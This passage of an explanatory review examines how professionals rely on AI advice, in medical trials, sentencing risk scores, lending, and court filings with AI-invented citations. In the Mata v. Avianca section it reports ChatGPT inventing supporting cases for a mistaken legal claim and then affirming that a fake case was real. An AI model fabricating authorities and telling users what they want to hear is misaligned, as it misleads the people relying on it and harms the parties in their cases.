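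Mori also worked on a Norwegian study that found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed.

| | Poland: at least one adenoma or cancer found | Norway: at least one polyp of 5 mm or more found |
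|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 31.5% |
| Unaided, after exposure | 22.4% | 30.0% |

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary. The Norwegian count also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show a decline limited to polyps that small.

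The Norwegian doctors may have lost some skill even though the study found "no significant change". For the six experienced doctors, who most resemble the Polish group, the data are consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The seven less experienced doctors found more with its help (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but they were learning throughout the study, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. A convincing test would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not for several months and then compare their unaided work.

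### Mammography and the cancers found later

The large Swedish screening trial MASAI makes a much stronger comparison because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Its higher detection rate with AI doesn't by itself rule out omission errors. If the radiologists had stopped looking closely at areas the AI left unmarked, as readers did in the British eye-tracking study, some of the tumours they missed would have appeared before the next screening.

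In the trial's 2026 follow-up, Sánchez reported 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI support therefore did not cause a large increase in missed cancers, though an increase of up to 18% remains possible. The false-alarm rate was the same in both groups, and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

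Screening also caught a larger share of all the cancers diagnosed, 80.5% compared with 73.8%. The increase may partly reflect overdiagnosis, because the share also rises when screening finds a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that radiologists working with AI can improve screening in routine practice. But because it compares two ways of running a screening programme, it doesn't show how often individual radiologists accepted wrong advice from the AI. They may have accepted it regularly and still found more cancers overall.

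### Better notes in Kenya, but no clear change in recovery

Clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of Kenya's primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of these officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and comment on them.

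Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose officers had the AI tool and 2.0% of 4,654 whose officers did not. But the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. That amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could range from 13 fewer to one more.

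Experts who reviewed notes from 2,000 visits found a clearer benefit. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and treatment plans improved by a similar amount. But the tool comments on what officers write, so better record-keeping may explain part of the improvement. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed malnutrition, although those comparisons involved few patients.

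An earlier study of almost the same tool, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. All the clinicians surveyed said it had improved the care they gave. Some patients may well have benefited. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed. But a few such cases would hardly change a failure rate of 2%, and most patients in primary care recover whether or not the diagnosis was right.

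The trial also provides rare data on reliance in daily work. The tool issued a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful, and experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts. They rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

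The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these could have involved neutral or bad advice, so at least 634 involved advice the experts had approved. The main problem was therefore probably underreliance, although an officer who had examined the patient may have had reasons that were not recorded in the notes. The 42 pieces of bad advice are too few to estimate overreliance precisely.

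### Searching doctors' notes for signs of AI

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tried to detect whether an AI had changed what doctors thought. At two hospitals in western China, they randomly assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot gave the specialist a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses. Consultations were 29% shorter when the specialist had a report.

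The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, on a sample of 876 sets of doctors' notes. It did little better than chance at identifying which doctors had seen a report. The notes from both groups also listed similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. Tao and colleagues call these results compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

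The same doctors' notes agreed with the chatbot on 66.7% of diagnoses, contradicted it on no more than 5.7%, and were blank for the rest. When a doctor recorded a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's more than 90% of the time. A reader might conclude from that figure alone that the doctors were copying the chatbot, or from the classifier's result alone that they were ignoring it.

Neither result shows whether the chatbot influenced the doctors' diagnoses. Doctors and a competent chatbot should often agree even without influence, because both will often be right. The classifier tested only for an overall difference between two sets of notes. If the chatbot led doctors to change one patient's diagnosis from asthma to bronchitis and another's from bronchitis to asthma, the two sets would look the same. The researchers had also made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone.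 And 63 of the 111 specialists said that they valued the chatbot's diagnostic suggestions, which would be surprising if the suggestions had no influence.

A better comparison would have had every patient talk to the chatbot and then hidden half the reports from the doctors, as the Madrid copilot study did.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Virginia added a risk score to its felony sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that defendants with high scores then received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. A general change in sentencing policy could not easily explain this, because it would tend to move sentences for both groups in the same direction. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over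 time.

Judges also departed from the scores by being systematically lenient towards young defendants, although youth strongly predicts reoffending. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. Like the participants in Chan's lending experiment, judges may have believed the predictions but objected to acting on them.

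Other departures are harder to defend. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright (2019) found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* that judges were more likely to override that default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. The defendants may have differed in ways that judges could see but the researcher's data left out. Even so, a court should break down its override rate by type of defendant, because the overall rate could stay low while one group bore most of the harsher departures.

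The Dane County trial randomly varied whether judges saw a score for each defendant. Neither state did this, but the states' records cover far more judges over a longer period, long enough for the judges' habits to change.

### When loan officers add profit

In the loan-evaluation field experiment, people who worked with an algorithm made better decisions than the algorithm alone. The results were less favorable at a Chinese small-business lender that Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. In 2021, the company began letting an AI decide every application. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI rejected so many applicants that the company hired loan officers in 2023 to make the final decisions. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour and then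 decides.

For each loan approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. Officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans. The median difference was almost zero, but on average officers lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, which suggests that their worst decisions cost more than their best ones gained.

Officers added more when their comments showed that they had learned something the data did not capture, such as who supplied the business, whether relatives would help with repayments, or why the borrower was being sued. They did worse in three kinds of situation:

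- They had personal ties to the borrower or to the colleague who brought in the application, or they were behind on their approval targets.
- The case was complicated, because the borrower also owed money elsewhere or worked in an industry the officer didn't know.
- They were probably tired, during the busiest hours or in the half hour before dinner.

Chen and colleagues found that complexity and fatigue together explained much more of the variation than the officers' extra information did. In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging officers on how many of their loans defaulted, as well as on how many they approved. This gave officers more reason to be careful but didn't increase their capacity for attention. Their extra information then added more to profit, and most of the conflicts of interest did less damage, but complexity and fatigue did more damage.

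These are associations, and an officer who writes long comments may be a better officer. The data also include only approved loans. They omit cases where an officer refused a bad applicant whom the AI would have accepted, so the study may understate what officers contribute. Nobody knows how a borrower would have behaved on the AI's terms, so the AI's results in the comparison are always estimates.

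The company had brought in loan officers to approve applicants whom the AI was turning away. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved, but because of why they were brought in, this doesn't by itself show that they deeply distrusted the AI.

### What the logs would have to record

An agreement rate can't show overreliance on its own, even when it rises. If a hospital's radiologists agreed with their software 85% of the time last year and 95% this year, they may have stopped checking, or the supplier may have improved the software. To tell these apart, the hospital would need a log of four things for each case:

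- The first judgement, made before the person saw any advice. Without it, the hospital can't tell influence from coincidence.
- The advice exactly as it appeared, with any explanation and the version of the software.
- The final decision.
- The outcome, such as a biopsy result or a repaid loan, which shows who was right.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, collected something close to this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. Physicians saw the same patients and assessed both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This avoids a weakness of the Kenyan review of notes, because the physicians could judge the plans using what they saw of the patient as well as the written record.

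Outcomes are the hardest part to collect, for hospitals as well as lenders. A hospital rarely orders a biopsy when the radiologist and the software both find nothing, so the cases in which both are wrong are the least likely to be logged as errors. A hospital could send a random sample of the scans in which both found nothing to a specialist who has seen neither result.

The log would also have to be large. Suppose the software is wrong on 5% of cases, and the radiologist's first answer is right on half of those. Then only 25 in every 1,000 cases can show whether she gives up a right answer for a wrong one. To estimate how often she does so to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 100 such cases, or 4,000 logged decisions. One radiologist might take months to produce them, but a large department could do it much faster. The department could also ask for a first judgement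 on only a random share of cases, to limit the extra work and any change in behaviour it causes.

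## Case reports and surveys

A judge can order a lawyer to explain under oath how a false citation got into a brief, so court orders can describe a single failure in more detail than most logs. They don't show how often such failures happen, because courts hold hearings only about briefs that raised suspicion.

### Invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

In the first widely known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. The judge's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (Castel, 2023) describes what Mata's lawyers did next.

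Steven Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the limit, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up. LLRX describes this as a recurring pattern in which a user asks for support for a mistaken legal claim and the AI supplies plausible arguments with false authorities instead of correcting the claim.

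Schwartz had only excerpts of the decisions. He testified that he had found two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database. He also looked for one called *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and relied on it anyway. (It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before filing the brief or only before a later affidavit.) He told the court he had thought missing cases might be unpublished or hard to get.

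Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't look at any of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers didn't withdraw the brief, and when Judge Castel ordered them to file copies of the cases, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and wrote in his order that the record would have looked very different if they had admitted the truth early.

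LoDuca never looked at the evidence, while Schwartz looked, found nothing and explained away the lack of results. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of commission errors covers both. A reminder to check might have helped LoDuca, but Schwartz also needed to know that a chatbot could invent a case. This relies on Schwartz's own account, though, which he gave while facing sanctions, and Castel rejected parts of it as not credible.

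### Real cases with invented quotations

Specialist research tools are less likely to give lawyers a case that doesn't exist, but Magesh and colleagues found that they can still misdescribe a real one. *United States v. Farris* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2026) shows how such an error reached a court.

Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, represented John Farris at public expense. Farris had pleaded guilty and was appealing against a sentence increase imposed for his leading role in drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it in October 2025. The file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results", which first suggested to the judges that AI had been used.

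The three passages that the judges queried cited real sources but contained invented quotations. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, but the court had upheld that increase. A second case, *Anthony*, was decided on a counting question that had nothing to do with Farris.

If Howe had searched for both cases by name, he would have found nothing wrong. He needed to read them to catch the errors, and that might have taken half an hour. He had already spent six hours on the draft, so lack of effort doesn't explain much. He worked on improving the text but did too little to check it. The judges refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from it and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

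A lawyer who has been told about an error may still correct only part of it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which opposing lawyers complained of invented quotations and legal claims. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief the next day. The new brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

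Time pressure played a larger part in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer for 17 years, testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. He didn't verify the quotations before telling his assistant to file the brief. When the plaintiff pointed out that some were invented, Renfer told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. He didn't admit using AI until the judge took him through the false passages at a hearing. By then he had decided to leave his job, and the court limited its sanction to a public reprimand.

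The court also noted that Renfer's legal arguments were valid. His position was defensible but his support for it was false, so an experimenter who scored only his conclusion would have found no error. If the judge had accepted his first explanation, the case would have been recorded as a clerical error.

### An order from a judge's own chambers

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named plaintiffs who weren't part of the case, misquoted the law and cited cases that don't appear to exist, according to a newspaper report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025).

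Wingate later explained in a letter, quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025), that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. His staff normally review drafts several times and run them through cite-checking software, but he wrote that this early draft went out before any of those checks.

Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the state's lawyers complained, but The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the replacement still cited a case that doesn't appear to exist. A mix-up of drafts can't easily explain that error. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printing rule looks particularly useful, because staff will find out that a case doesn't exist when they try to print it.

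In October 2026 an appeals court overturned a later injunction in the same dispute and sent the case to a different judge. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the court found that an observer might question whether the proceedings had been impartial. News From The States reports that a lawyer defending Wingate's ruling had called the errors serious but argued that it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate" to grant the order. He may be right, because Wingate could have decided first and had the reasons written afterwards. The published text doesn't show whether he did. But judges write reasons partly to test their own conclusions, and they can't do that with invented authorities.

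Dechert also describes an Oklahoma judge who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and issued an order citing two nonexistent cases.

### What the count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases* since 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It doesn't try to cover every false citation. The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

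Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885, and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction, so the total number of entries is not a count of disciplined lawyers. Entries involving lawyers had risen from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. Only 117 entries named the tool. ChatGPT was the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers.

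Counts of court cases don't give a failure rate, because courts may not catch every brief that contains false material. Suppose court opinions identify 400 such briefs in three months. Those could be 80% of 500 or 1% of 40,000. Even if researchers knew the total, they would also need the number of briefs written with AI to calculate a rate. To measure overreliance, they would also need to know which errors lawyers corrected before filing.

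The trend is just as hard to read. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. That is plausible, but there are other explanations:

- AI tools may now misdescribe real cases more often and invent fewer, and courts are less likely to notice a misdescribed case.
- Judges may have stopped writing about an error that no longer seems remarkable.
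- Recent quarters may be incomplete. The list grew by 150 between mid-October and late November, but only 117 cases had been logged for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

The breakdown of errors in the list has the same weakness. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases may be the most common because AI produces more of them or because they are the easiest to catch.

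Columbia University researchers found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research, in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. They could calculate these rates because they examined papers from the database instead of starting with publicized scandals. Researchers could calculate a similar rate for legal briefs by checking every citation in a random sample from court records.

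### Why medicine and finance leave fewer traces

Documented cases of a doctor or loan officer following wrong AI output are much harder to find. Their scarcity is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, given how readily clinicians accepted wrong advice in trials. A false citation is unusually easy to expose because it appears in a public document, anyone with a legal database can check it, and the other side has a strong reason to do so. Opposing parties found the errors in *Mata*, *Fivehouse* and Wingate's order.

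In medicine, no opposing side rereads a patient's scan. If a tumour appears a year later, an expert may conclude that the radiologist missed it. But unless the hospital kept a record of what the software displayed, the expert can't tell whether the software misled her or she would have missed the tumour anyway. Patients' records are also private, and many malpractice claims settle without a published judgment. In the Kenyan trial, experts found the bad advice only by going back through the alerts.

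It is even harder to tell from a loan file whether the score was wrong. If an applicant with a predicted 5% risk of default does default, the score may still have been right, because one in 20 such borrowers is expected to. A lender can find a faulty score only by looking at many loans together, and no single officer's decision stands out among them.

Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*, covers a public embarrassment for the accounting firm over a document that outsiders could check. The article cites GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. The KPMG report wasn't advice on a loan or an investment, so the case provides little evidence about how finance staff make those decisions.

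### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can reach people whose errors nobody caught, but many measure only whether people use AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. She also cites a report by 8am, which sells software to law firms, in which most legal professionals said they used general-purpose AI tools at work. Neither figure shows whether anyone opened a case that AI had cited, and she gives no sample size or response rate for either.

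In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Participants also said their effort had shifted from gathering information to verifying it.

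The respondents were online volunteers, so the survey has no meaningful response rate and can't represent doctors, lawyers or lenders. Microsoft sells generative AI, but the result doesn't make its products look good, so commercial bias seems a minor worry. The larger problem is that the same people reported both their confidence and their thinking, and nobody checked whether the AI's output was right. Someone who has found a tool reliable for a routine task may be confident in it and sensibly check less.

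Response rates matter more when a survey claims to describe a profession. Suppose 200 of 1,000 lawyers reply and 90% of them say they always check citations. If only half of the other 800 always check them, the true figure is 58%, even if everyone who replied was honest.

Honest survey answers can also mislead because "checking" can mean different things. Schwartz could truthfully have said in a survey that he had looked up some of ChatGPT's cases, and Howe could truthfully have said that he had spent six hours reviewing an AI draft. The Indian law students who rated how often they checked citations could have meant reading the cases or only confirming that they existed.

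When researchers have both people's own accounts of their behaviour and a record of it, the two often differ. For example, the airline pilots in the simulator shut down an engine in response to a warning, although they said such a warning wouldn't lead them to do so.
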